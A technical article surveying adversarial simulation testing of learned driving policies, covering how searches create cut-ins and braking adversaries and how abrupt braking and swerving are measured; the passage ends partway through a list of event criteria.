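# Detecting Unexpected Braking and Swerving by Driving Policies under Adversarial Testing

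## Driving policies, adversarial road users and unexpected responses

In many current automated vehicles, a neural network trained on data turns information about the road into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers call this network a driving policy. Before trusting a policy in traffic, developers test it in simulated encounters, many of them deliberately difficult, such as a car cutting in, the vehicle in front braking hard, or someone running a red light. Recording whether the vehicle hit anything is not enough, because a policy can avoid every collision and still brake violently for a car that merged gently, or swerve towards the next lane. On a real road, nearby drivers would have to cope with these responses.

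The policy under test is the trained system whose responses a test measures. The test vehicle, which most papers call the "ego", is the vehicle this policy controls.

### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

In machine learning, a policy is a mapping from observed states to actions. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 instead uses "driving policy" to mean the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" of a vehicle (ISO, 2022), which a person can write down and check. A trained policy contains no such list of rules. A network computes its responses, so usually the only way to find out how it will respond to a given cut-in is to run it.

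Some policies take a structured description of the scene as input. *Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) gives its network a list of nearby elements and their positions relative to the vehicle. Lanes, stop signs and crossings come from a detailed map, while traffic lights, cars, cyclists and pedestrians come from the perception system. The network returns an action, a simple motion model converts the action into the vehicle's next position, and the cycle repeats. End-to-end policies don't use such a list. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests two of them, UniAD and VAD, which take camera images and return a planned path. When a policy brakes for no obvious reason, knowing its input helps narrow down the cause. A network that takes images may have misread them, but if the simulator supplies exact positions, the problem is in the decision.

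The simplest way to train a policy by imitation is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded state. A small error then puts the vehicle somewhere the human never went, and because the network has no example for that position, its next error tends to be larger. This problem is called covariate shift. Scheel and colleagues addressed it by letting the policy drive during training, in a simulator built from 100 hours of recorded driving, and penalising the distance between its path and the human's at every step. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, the simulator scores the outcomes with a reward, and training shifts the network towards actions that score well. The two approaches are easy to combine. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that takes the recorded human path as its reference.

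Neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning settles how hard a policy should brake for a mild cut-in. An imitating policy learns only from the cut-ins its human drivers happened to meet, and close ones are rare. A policy trained on a reward learns whatever trade-off the reward sets. If the reward penalizes contact heavily and discomfort lightly, the policy can score well by braking hard at the first sign of trouble.

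### Replaying a log and closing the loop

The simplest test, called open-loop testing, replays a log of a human's drive. The recording supplies every observation, the policy returns an action, and an evaluator compares that action with what the human driver did. The policy's actions don't move the vehicle, so if it commands full braking, the next frame still reflects the human driver's position and speed. Open-loop testing takes little compute, but it cannot show what an abrupt response leads to.

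In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the test vehicle according to the policy's actions, computes an observation from the new position and passes it back to the policy. How the other road users behave is a separate design choice. *DriveE2E* (2025) closes the loop only for the test vehicle, whose observations come from the simulator, while every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defends replayed traffic for testing, on the grounds that it is the same every time and that a reactive traffic model would mix its own errors with those of the system under test.

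That defence is fair as long as the test vehicle stays near its recorded trajectory, but hard braking takes it away from that trajectory. A replayed car that followed the human driver at 20 m will keep its recorded speed and hit the slowed test vehicle, which few real drivers would do. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replayed traffic produced many collisions when the test vehicle departed from the log, and that every learned traffic model it compared produced substantially fewer.

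Reactive traffic requires a model of how other vehicles respond. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle in front and the rate at which that gap is closing. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula with a learned model in nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded driving, and reports more realistic interactions. However, a model that matches recorded driving more closely does not necessarily react better to new situations. In *ReactSim-Bench*, the traffic model MTR matched recorded motion less well than another model, CTG, but collided less often with a test vehicle that did something not in the log. Any claim about what the car behind would have done therefore depends on the traffic model used, which testers should name.

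### Adversaries

An adversary is a simulated road user controlled by a search algorithm that tries to make the policy under test fail. Difficult situations are rare in ordinary traffic, real or simulated, so testers use adversaries to create them on demand. Search methods range from random sampling to reinforcement learning.

Geng and colleagues run each recorded stretch of traffic twice. In the first run, all surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths while the platform records how the policy under test drives. A prediction model then generates plausible alternative paths for one of those vehicles, and the platform selects the path most likely to conflict with the policy's recorded drive. The vehicle follows that path in the second run. The scores of UniAD and VAD dropped sharply when tested this way.

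Such a plan can fail because the policy reacts in the second run and may not be where it was in the first. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, call the general problem closed-loop drift. In their example, an oncoming car is meant to confront a test vehicle turning left, but the test vehicle approaches more cautiously than planned, and the oncoming car passes before the test vehicle arrives. To correct for drift, they use a controller that adjusts the other vehicles' speeds, routes and roles during the run.

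They also check whether the intended interaction took place before they judge the response, since an uneventful run may mean only that the adversary arrived late. For a cut-in, an actor must start in the adjacent lane, move into the test vehicle's lane in front of it and within 1 m of it, and complete the merge 0.5 to 10 m ahead. Against two rule-based policies not used in the tuning, a scripted method reached on average one of these three stages after thirty attempts to find a good configuration, while the controller reached all three on the first attempt.

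### What a collision count leaves out

A policy under test may avoid the car ahead by braking into the path of the car behind. If the driver behind reacts in time, or the simulator contains no car behind, there is no collision to count. If there is a collision, the scoring rule may ignore it. Under the rules in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, a policy loses points for hitting stopped road users, road users ahead of it, and those in the next lane while it changes lanes. It loses nothing when another vehicle runs into it from behind. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) keeps that exemption and specifies that contact from behind counts only if the test vehicle was changing lanes, meaning that it overlapped two lanes and was drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m.

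The exemption makes sense for replayed traffic, where following vehicles that cannot brake would otherwise add many false collisions to the score. But in a test of hard braking, it excludes the event the tester most needs to see.

Scheel and colleagues counted front, side and rear collisions separately. Their method and a comparison policy, cloned with artificial disturbances in its training, had similar normalised counts of front collisions (15 and 16), but the comparison policy had 411 rear collisions against 101 for their method. Replayed following vehicles probably account for some of the rear collisions, but both policies faced the same traffic. Plain cloning had the most collisions on every side but by far the best comfort score, about 93,000 against 637,000 for their method, where lower is better. The collision counts alone would not have revealed this difference in comfort. It may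 come from giving policies the vehicle's own recent motion as an input, since all the policies that received it scored near 600,000 or above.

Rong and colleagues record five kinds of failure: collision, near-collision, harsh swerving, running off the road, and not returning to normal driving afterwards. They do not include hard braking.

Outside the simulator, hard braking led Zoox, a US operator of driverless vehicles, to recall 258 of them in March 2025. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, the vehicles could "brake hard unexpectedly" when, for instance, a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. When it closed its investigation, NHTSA concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone such as a pedestrian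 or cyclist who has no car body around them. In its own filing, Zoox described the braking differently, writing that the software may have "braked unnecessarily hard".

### An invented cut-in

The following encounter is invented, with round numbers.

| Road user | Position when the adversary enters the lane | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Test vehicle | – | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Adversary | 15 m ahead of the test vehicle | 22 m/s (about 79 km/h) |
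| Third car | 20 m behind the test vehicle | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |

The distances are bumper-to-bumper gaps. The policy under test brakes at 7 m/s² for 1.5 s, slowing the test vehicle from 25 m/s to 14.5 m/s without touching the adversary. The outcome for the third car, behind the test vehicle, depends on how quickly its driver reacts, which the set-up does not specify. The adversary merges too far away to meet Rong and colleagues' criterion for a cut-in, which must end within 10 m of the test vehicle.

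### Three meanings of "unexpected"

People who call this braking unexpected may mean different things. In the two Zoox phrases, "unexpectedly" describes somebody's surprise, while "unnecessarily" describes the situation. ISO lists "unexpected behaviour" arising from a decision-making algorithm among the causes of hazards, but does not define "unexpected". Three meanings need to be distinguished because each requires a different measurement.

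A response is unwarranted if it is stronger than the situation required. To judge that, a tester needs a rule for what the situation required as well as a measurement of the braking. One candidate is required deceleration, the smallest constant braking that would avoid a collision from a given moment. Another is a reference driver, a model of a competent driver whose response the tester compares with the policy's. An unwarranted response can be predictable. If a policy brakes at 7 m/s² for every car that merges 15 m ahead, its developer can fully predict the braking, which may still be unwarranted every time.

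A response can also differ from the policy's own behaviour in near-identical situations. Suppose the policy brakes at 7 m/s² when the gap is 15 m and at 1 m/s² when it is 15.5 m. A tester can see that something is probably wrong without deciding how much braking is correct. The tester compares the policy's responses across runs whose starting conditions differ slightly. A sharp change is occasionally right, though. Near the point where braking alone can no longer prevent a collision, a half-metre difference in the gap may justify changing lane instead of braking.

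Lastly, a response can be unexpected in the sense that it is absent from the developer's list of known failures. The vehicle's motion alone cannot show this, because the same braking stops being new once an engineer has logged it. A new response may also be correct, such as an emergency stop in a situation that nobody had anticipated. To identify new responses, engineers take the runs that a metric has flagged, group those with the same triggering situation, response and probable cause into failure modes, and compare each group with the stored record.

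For any of these purposes, testers usually look first at abrupt responses, meaning braking or steering whose strength or rate of change exceeds a stated threshold.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Faults such as a bad circuit fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO's example of a SOTIF problem is an emergency braking system that works as designed but mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the poor recognition it exposes is a performance insufficiency, which may be known or unknown at any given time. The current edition dates from 2022. Its successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was a working draft in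 July 2026.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them. According to the summary in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the developer must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and reduce it by changing the function. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer must show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. One available method is to search for these scenarios by varying a scenario's parameters systematically or at random. Adversarial testing is a more directed way to search. Each hazardous scenario it finds becomes known, so engineers can work on it.

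It is not clear how much this lowers risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's goal as minimising the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, and holds that fewer of them means less risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk depends on how likely each scenario is and how severe the harm would be. An adversary might find hundreds of hazardous cut-ins that almost never occur on the road and miss a common one.

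The sorting also depends on what the developer counts as hazardous. ISO allows an acceptance criterion to include physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous, and a limit on braking could be one of them. A developer whose only criterion is contact with the vehicle ahead would classify the invented cut-in as known and not hazardous.

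## How adversarial road-user behaviour is found

In the invented cut-in, a person chose the distance (15 m ahead) and speed (22 m/s) at which the adversary enters the lane. A search chooses such values automatically, and the behaviour it finds depends heavily on which parameters it is allowed to vary and what counts as failure.

### The objective and the loop

Most searches maximise something of the form

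J(a) = F(a, π) − λ · D(a)

where a is the adversary's behaviour and π is the policy under test. F is a failure score, for instance how close the two vehicles came. D measures how implausible the adversary's motion is, and λ sets how much that matters. With λ at zero, the best adversary is often a car that drives straight at the test vehicle. With λ very large, the search returns ordinary traffic. Many searches also impose hard limits, such as a maximum acceleration, and reject any behaviour that exceeds them, however well it scores.

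The behaviour a can be as little as two numbers, the gap and the speed at which a car cuts in. It can also be an acceleration for every fraction of a second, or a complete path for every vehicle in the scene. A search with more freedom can find more kinds of failure, but it can also produce more kinds of nonsensical behaviour.

A typical search runs like this:

1. Load a starting scene, often a few seconds of recorded traffic, and choose the vehicle or vehicles to control.
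2. Propose a behaviour for them.
3. Discard the proposal if it breaks a hard limit.
4. Run the encounter in closed-loop simulation, with the policy under test driving the test vehicle.
5. Compute the failure score from the run and subtract the penalty for implausible motion.
6. Use the result to adjust the next proposal, and return to step 2 until a failure occurs or the budget runs out.

Step 4 takes the most computation. The policy is also usually a black box, so the tester can see its actions but cannot calculate how a small change in the adversary's path would alter them. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the next proposal without that information.

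### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning adversary is itself a driving policy, trained on a reward that rises as the policy under test gets into more danger. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) describes an early example with two vehicles on a straight motorway and the adversary in front. Every 40 ms, the adversary's network receives the following vehicle's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the vehicles, and the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. The network then outputs the adversary's next acceleration. The reward at each step is one divided by the headway in seconds, capped at 100, so a headway of 2 s gives a reward of 0.5 and a headway of 0.5 s gives a reward of 2.

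This reward does not penalise implausible motion. Instead, hard limits keep the adversary's motion plausible by restricting its acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and its speed to a motorway range, such as 17 to 30 m/s. Kuutti and colleagues chose these limits partly because other researchers' earlier, unconstrained adversary had learned to approach its target from behind at high speed, which shows little about the target.

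The adversarial tests targeted two policies, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, both meant to keep a headway of 2 s. Both had already driven for ten simulated hours without a collision behind a lead vehicle that performed hand-designed manoeuvres, including emergency ones. Over 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, the adversarial tests produced 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the reinforcement-learning policy. All 16 occurred in tests that allowed the adversary to exceed 30 m/s, the highest speed in that policy's training.

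The collisions showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating whenever its headway exceeded 2 s, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversary learned to let a gap open, wait until the test vehicle was accelerating hard to close it, and then brake as strongly as its limit allowed. Each training run tended to settle on one such tactic, and the tactics differed between runs. The 11,227 collisions therefore represent far fewer separate weaknesses, and a tester who trains only one adversary will probably find only one way to make the policy fail.

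Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, let the adversary steer as well. They tested adaptive cruise control combined with a lane-changing rule, rather than a trained policy. The adversary observes its surroundings through simulated laser scanners and drives ahead of several vehicles running this system. It succeeds if two of those vehicles come unsafely close to each other while it keeps its own safe distance throughout. It therefore cannot succeed by getting itself hit, and the failure has to come from how the vehicles behind it respond.

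The comparison method was cross-entropy search, which samples parameter values for a manoeuvre template and concentrates later samples around the most successful earlier ones.

| Setting | Measure | Cross-entropy search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Failures found per 1,000 samples | 528 | 104 |
| Single lane | Time per simulation | 3.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Several lanes | Failures found per 1,000 samples | 118 | 155 |
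| Several lanes | Time per simulation | 2.2 s | 7.2 s |

Reinforcement learning found more failures in the multi-lane setting, where lateral movement mattered. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template suited the single-lane setting particularly well. However, the reinforcement-learning simulations took over three times as long in the multi-lane setting, so cross-entropy search found about two and a half times as many failures per hour of simulation. The evidence that the learned adversary drove more realistically in that setting is also weak. Its average divergence from an ordinary driver was lower (0.009 against 0.087), but the standard deviations were about 0.15 or more.

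### Searching inside a learned model of traffic

Reinforcement learning can need thousands of runs to train an effective adversary. STRIVE, a method introduced by Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, avoids this by optimising each scene directly. It uses a traffic model trained on nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban drives. The model represents each vehicle's possible future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder turns all the vehicles' vectors into paths. The decoder outputs accelerations and passes them through a simple model of how a car steers, so even an improbable vector yields motion a car could physically make.

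The model also assigns a probability to every latent vector, given the map and the recent past. This probability provides the penalty D with little extra work, because implausible futures have improbable vectors.

Each scene lasts 8 s. The search keeps the first 2 s as recorded and changes the remaining 6 s by adjusting the vectors of all the surrounding vehicles at once. It minimises the sum of four terms: the distance to the test vehicle, the improbability of the vectors, their departure from the recorded scene, and a penalty for surrounding vehicles hitting each other or leaving the road. The distance term gives the most weight to the vehicle and moment closest to contact, so one vehicle gradually becomes the adversary without being chosen in advance.

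That vehicle is also exempt from most of the improbability penalty. Rempe and colleagues chose this because their training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard for any vehicle to cause one. The choice is understandable, but it makes the penalty weakest for the vehicle whose behaviour matters most.

When the planner is a black box, the search cannot directly calculate how its vehicle will respond. Rempe and colleagues therefore add the test vehicle to the traffic model with its own latent vector, and keep adjusting that vector to match what the real planner does. The search can then calculate how to move the other road users relative to this stand-in. For a rule-based planner, the stand-in ended 1.23 m from the true path, which is tolerable for a vehicle about 4 m long.

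The search caused collisions with the rule-based planner in 27.4% of fewer than 500 preselected scenes, compared with 1.2% before modification. A scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. Another experiment compared the method with a search that directly adjusted the accelerations of one preselected vehicle. The test vehicle in this experiment replayed its recorded path. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, the adversary's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² with the traffic model and 2.00 m/s² without it.

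### Guided diffusion

More recent methods often replace the latent vectors with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise that has been added to recorded traffic. To generate new traffic, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps. Guidance adjusts the traffic slightly at each step to lower an "energy", a formula that gives low values to the behaviour the tester wants. The same traffic model can serve many kinds of adversary without retraining.

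In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate energy function for each manoeuvre and tested them in nuPlan. For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the adversary's predicted path and the centre line of the test vehicle's lane, so lowering it moves the adversary into that lane. For braking, the energy penalises any forward progress beyond that of a car slowing at a set rate. Another term penalises leaving the road. A person selects the adversary, and a distance or speed trigger starts the manoeuvre.

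The intersection scenarios used an energy based on time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. Used directly, this energy can steer the adversary toward the test vehicle's current position and cause abrupt crashes that leave no time to react. A correction compares the adversary's position at each moment with where the test vehicle is expected to be slightly later, so the adversary heads for a future meeting point.

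Two diffusion-based policies were tested against a combined cut-in and braking manoeuvre in 25 hand-picked scenes. Collisions for which the test vehicle was at fault rose from 4% to 23% for one policy and to 26% for the other. This difference is too small to separate the policies, since a single scene accounts for 4 percentage points. Their overall nuPlan scores differ more. The policy that scored higher without an adversary (85 vs 80) scored lower with one (54 vs 67). In the cut-in and braking encounters, both policies only braked and never tried to steer around the adversary.

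Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, aim for collisions more directly with a method they call E². If u is the push added at each step and g the strength of the noise at that step, their method minimises the expected value of

Φ + λ ∫ ½ |u/g|² dt

where Φ is low when the finished traffic leads to a failure. There can also be a running cost along the way. This is the generic objective with its sign reversed, and the penalty has an exact meaning. The integral, averaged over the generated traffic, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between guided and unguided traffic, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The algorithm they actually run is an approximation. At each step it follows the gradients of two terms, one for physical and legal feasibility and one for the intended failure, and a setting η fixes the strength of the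 second.

Guiding every vehicle would disturb the whole scene, so the method first chooses which ones to guide. It runs the scene once without guidance, estimates time to collision for every pair of vehicles, and looks for small groups in which every pair is at risk of colliding. Vehicles that appear repeatedly in these groups become candidates. A small language model then removes irrelevant candidates, such as parked cars that block nothing. Partway through denoising, the method also blends in a rough plan of the intended interaction, so the denoising model doesn't have to produce a rare pattern by chance.

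On nuScenes, 60.29% of the encounters ended in a collision, against 51.28% for the strongest earlier method in the comparison, by Rempe and colleagues. On nuPlan, with no retraining, the rate was 78.57%, against 57.14% for an extended version of Safe-Sim, another guided diffusion method. I would put more weight on the nuScenes gain, because the nuPlan comparison included only one other method and both nuPlan figures are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the set of scenes was small.

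Much of the collision rate comes from choosing the right vehicles as adversaries. Guo and colleagues found collisions in 28.57% of encounters when they picked the same number of adversaries at random, 31.43% when they selected them by risk groups alone, and 53.57% when they added the feasibility filter. The collision rate also depends on the policy under test. At the same strength of guidance, a rule-based lane follower and the Intelligent Driver Model each collided in 51.43% of encounters, and a partly learned policy in 25.71%. But the partly learned policy's collisions had an average impact speed of 19.7 m/s, compared with about 2 m/s for the other two.

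### When the policy departs from the plan

In the invented cut-in, closed-loop drift builds up quickly. After 1.5 s of braking, the test vehicle is 7.9 m short of where it would have been at constant speed. If it then holds 14.5 m/s, it falls another 10.5 m behind every second. An adversary aimed at a meeting point 3 s ahead would arrive while the test vehicle was still about 24 m away.

Rong and colleagues correct this drift during the run, while *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) corrects it between runs. A fine-tuned language model first chooses a type of collision, one vehicle to cause it, and up to two supporting vehicles that restrict the test vehicle's space without touching it. A trajectory generator then produces 32 candidate paths for each opponent, and a ranking function selects among them. Finally, the simulator runs the encounter with the policy reacting freely.

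If there is no collision, the search replaces the test vehicle's assumed path with the one it actually drove, then plans again. The new plan depends on how the test vehicle avoided the collision. If it braked early, the next attempt delays the conflict and leaves less room to brake. If it steered away, the next attempt blocks the side more firmly. If the two vehicles just missed each other, the search adjusts their arrival times. It allows five retries, with small changes to the end of the adversary's path in the last round.

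Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with three reactive controllers.

| Controller | Collisions without retries | Collisions with up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| Expert | 39.0% | 53.0% |

All three gains are larger than their 95% confidence intervals. The method's success rate was 92.6% against a test vehicle that only replayed a trajectory. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with closed-loop rates, because a reactive controller can brake, steer or change its timing. Success rates against replay are therefore weak evidence of how a policy responds.

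### What plausibility limits do and don't prevent

Wang and colleagues also switched their traffic rules and physical limits on and off. The traffic rules cover things like signals, lanes and collisions with irrelevant objects, while the physical limits restrict motion.

| Limits in force | Attack success | Acceleration violations | Lateral acceleration violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% |
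| Traffic rules only | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% |
| Physical limits only | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% |

With only the traffic rules in force, the search found adversaries that stayed on the road and obeyed the lights but accelerated implausibly. Adding the physical limits removed most of these and barely reduced success. Some remained, which is odd because the paper describes the constraints as hard gates. Anyone using such a method should therefore check the adversary's motion in each run instead of relying on the constraints.

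An overall realism score cannot replace that check. When Guo and colleagues dropped the feasibility term from their guidance, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88% and the average impact speed rose from 2.1 to 17.0 m/s. Their realism score, which compares statistics of the simulated motion with real driving, fell only from 0.746 to 0.729.

The limits on the adversary's motion also affect how a tester should interpret the policy's response. Kuutti and colleagues let their adversary brake at 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, so a following vehicle that brakes equally hard may be responding correctly. A motion within every limit can still be very rare on real roads, so failure rates from a search need a separate correction before they describe ordinary traffic.

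### Crashes that nobody could avoid

An adversary can stay within all its limits and still force a crash that no driver could have prevented, for instance by using other cars to box in the test vehicle. Such a crash gives developers nothing to fix. Kuutti and colleagues reduce the problem by placing the adversary in front of the test vehicle, because a collision is normally the following vehicle's fault. Chang and colleagues require the adversary to keep its distance, but neither method guarantees that the test vehicle could have avoided the crash.

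After their search produces a collision, Rempe and colleagues run a second optimisation to find a probable path that the test vehicle could have taken to avoid it. This optimisation keeps the other vehicles on their paths and varies the test vehicle's latent vector. If it finds no such path, they discard the scene. It found one for 86.8% of the collisions with the rule-based planner and 82.4% of those with the replayed vehicle. Collisions from behind were the hardest to avoid, usually because the following vehicle was negligent.

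A limitation of this check is its use of future information. The second optimisation uses the adversary's whole 6 s path, so it can start moving the test vehicle aside before the adversary has done anything suspicious, whereas a policy on the road has only past information. Finding a solution therefore shows that the crash was avoidable with foresight, but not that the policy should have avoided it. The check can also wrongly class an avoidable crash as unavoidable, because the optimiser may miss a solution that exists.

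*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds solvability into the search by looking for encounters where a collision is physically avoidable but the policy under test collides anyway. The paper calls this region the boundary band. At every step, the adversary, which is trained by reinforcement learning, receives a learned estimate of how close the test vehicle is to a collision and a feasibility score, σ, which falls below zero when no combination of braking and steering could prevent contact.

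The feasibility score starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye. Those rules are deliberately cautious, so Ruan and colleagues strip out the caution and assume that both vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the basic distance needed is then the difference between their stopping distances:

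d = v_r² / 2a_r − v_f² / 2a_f

where v is speed, a is maximum braking, and r and f stand for the rear and front vehicles. If both vehicles in the invented cut-in can brake at 8 m/s², this comes to 8.8 m. The actual gap is 15 m, so the test vehicle could avoid a collision even if the adversary made an emergency stop. The full score does a similar calculation sideways and allows for any room the test vehicle could still gain by steering.

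The search maximises expected risk while keeping expected feasibility above a threshold. In an average over a whole run, many easy moments could offset a few impossible ones, so Ruan and colleagues enforce the condition at each step. When σ is below the threshold or about to fall below it, training pushes the adversary towards feasible behaviour. Otherwise, it pushes the adversary towards higher risk.

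Across eight traffic situations in SafeBench, a test suite built on the CARLA driving simulator, 89.3% of runs with the method ended in a collision, against 83.1% with the best rival, and a smaller share of the moments before collision were physically impossible. The driving policies tested were very limited, however, and received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the vehicle's speed, its turning rate, and whether there was a vehicle in front. When more capable systems made an unprotected left turn, the collision rate was 11% for CARLA's own autopilot and 15% and 16% for two end-to-end systems, compared with 9%, 0% and 4% respectively under an older method.

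Ruan and colleagues do not need to know the adversary's future path, but they assume a driver with no reaction time. Their band is also poorly suited to finding overreaction. Close to the physical limit, only hard braking or sharp steering will avoid a crash, so an abrupt response is usually warranted. A mild cut-in that provokes needless braking at 7 m/s² is far from that limit.

### What a collision reward passes over

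Wang and colleagues treat early braking as a type of escape, and their next attempt changes the adversary so that braking no longer works. A needlessly violent stop that avoids contact therefore counts as a failed attack, although it may be the most useful result for a tester interested in abrupt responses.

A reward based on closeness can train the adversary away from the encounters in which the policy overreacts. In the invented cut-in, with the adversary holding 22 m/s, the headway reward of Kuutti and colleagues is higher when the policy brakes gently than when it brakes hard. When the policy brakes at 7 m/s², the headway rises from 0.6 s to about 1.3 s by the end of the braking, and the reward per step falls from 1.7 to 0.8. A policy that brakes at 1 m/s² lets the gap shrink to 10.5 m before the speeds match, so its headway drops to about 0.47 s and the reward rises to 2.1.

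Some methods leave more room for such encounters. The cut-in and braking energies of Pal and colleagues describe only the manoeuvre, so the encounter takes place whether the policy crashes, slows gently or brakes far too hard. Chang and colleagues' method would register hard braking if it brought the next vehicle too close, but not on an empty road. Rempe and colleagues list high acceleration among the undesirable behaviours a search could target, but optimise only for collisions between vehicles.

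The omission may carry over into training. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a lane-following policy on their adversarial encounters, it collided less often, but at the lower of two guidance strengths its mean acceleration rose by 27% on the scenes used for tuning. On separate test scenes, they report decreases of 98% and 131%. The second figure is hard to interpret, since the size of an acceleration cannot fall by more than 100%.

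Testers can recover some of the information a collision search discards by storing every run, including those that avoid a collision, and measuring the braking and steering afterwards. This takes little extra computation because the runs have already been simulated. But most of those runs will have been aimed at causing collisions, so finding overreactions efficiently requires a failure score that counts unnecessary braking or swerving even when no collision occurs.

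## Measuring abrupt braking and swerving

A simulator logs the test vehicle's position, speed and heading several times a second. To find abrupt responses, a tester converts these samples into accelerations, decides where each braking or steering event starts and ends, and compares the event with a threshold. Small choices, such as the length of an averaging window, can make the same stop look gentle or violent.

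### From logged motion to acceleration and jerk

Four formulas are enough for most measurements of abrupt braking and swerving. In them, v is the vehicle's speed, ψ is its heading in radians, and Δt is the time between samples. Δ before any other symbol means the change in that quantity from one sample to the next.

| Quantity | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration (along the vehicle's heading) | a = Δv / Δt | m/s² |
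| Longitudinal jerk | j = Δa / Δt | m/s³ |
| Yaw rate (how fast the heading turns) | ω = Δψ / Δt | rad/s |
| Lateral acceleration (across the heading) | a_lat = v · ω | m/s² |

Negative longitudinal acceleration is braking. The lateral formula holds as long as the tyres grip and the vehicle doesn't slide sideways. Lateral jerk is the change in lateral acceleration divided by Δt. Headings need care where they wrap round, because at ten samples a second the formula returns a yaw rate of about 63 rad/s for a step from +π to −π, even though the vehicle hasn't turned.

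If the log contains steering angles, a tester can calculate the yaw rate from those instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, move their simulated vehicle with a bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. In this model,

ω = v · tan(δ) / L

where δ is the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. For a car with 2.8 m between its axles, turning the front wheels by one degree at 25 m/s produces a lateral acceleration of about 3.9 m/s². At 10 m/s, it produces only 0.6 m/s². A small twitch in a policy's steering output is therefore far more serious on a motorway than in a car park.

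Each differentiation magnifies errors in the logged positions. If positions are sampled every 0.1 s with random errors of about 1 cm, an acceleration calculated from three neighbouring positions has a typical error of about 2.4 m/s². A jerk calculated from four has a typical error of about 45 m/s³, which is more than the jerk in most real braking. A simulator has exact values for speed and often for acceleration, so testers should log those directly. Positions estimated from cameras or other sensors need smoothing before differentiation.

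Even exact values can mislead if the simulator moves the vehicle unrealistically. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested DriveIRL, a planner that scores candidate paths by how closely they resemble human driving. Their simulator "teleported" the vehicle to the next point on its chosen path without modelling how a car moves, and they warn that this made jerk too high in some cases. The invented cut-in has the same defect, because its braking jumps instantly from zero to 7 m/s². That jump gives a jerk of 35 m/s³ when sampled every 0.2 s and 140 m/s³ when sampled every 0.05 s. Real brakes take time to build up force, so a jerk value means little unless the simulator models that delay.

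### From samples to events

A single sample above a threshold may be noise, and one long stop may contain fifty such samples. Testers therefore group samples into events.

Fleischer, Sirikanchittavon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification*, had to do this with very noisy data, since they tracked ordinary cars in traffic-camera footage from two intersections in Key West, Florida. They smooth the tracks with a moving average that gives recent positions the most weight, calculate each car's distance from the stop line, and differentiate that distance twice. A stretch of braking counts as an event only if it passes three checks:

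1. Deceleration exceeds 0.25 m/s² over an unbroken run of samples.
2. The 5th percentile of the acceleration values, which is close to the strongest braking but ignores the most extreme samples, reaches at least 85% of that trigger.
3. The event lasts at least 0.2 s.

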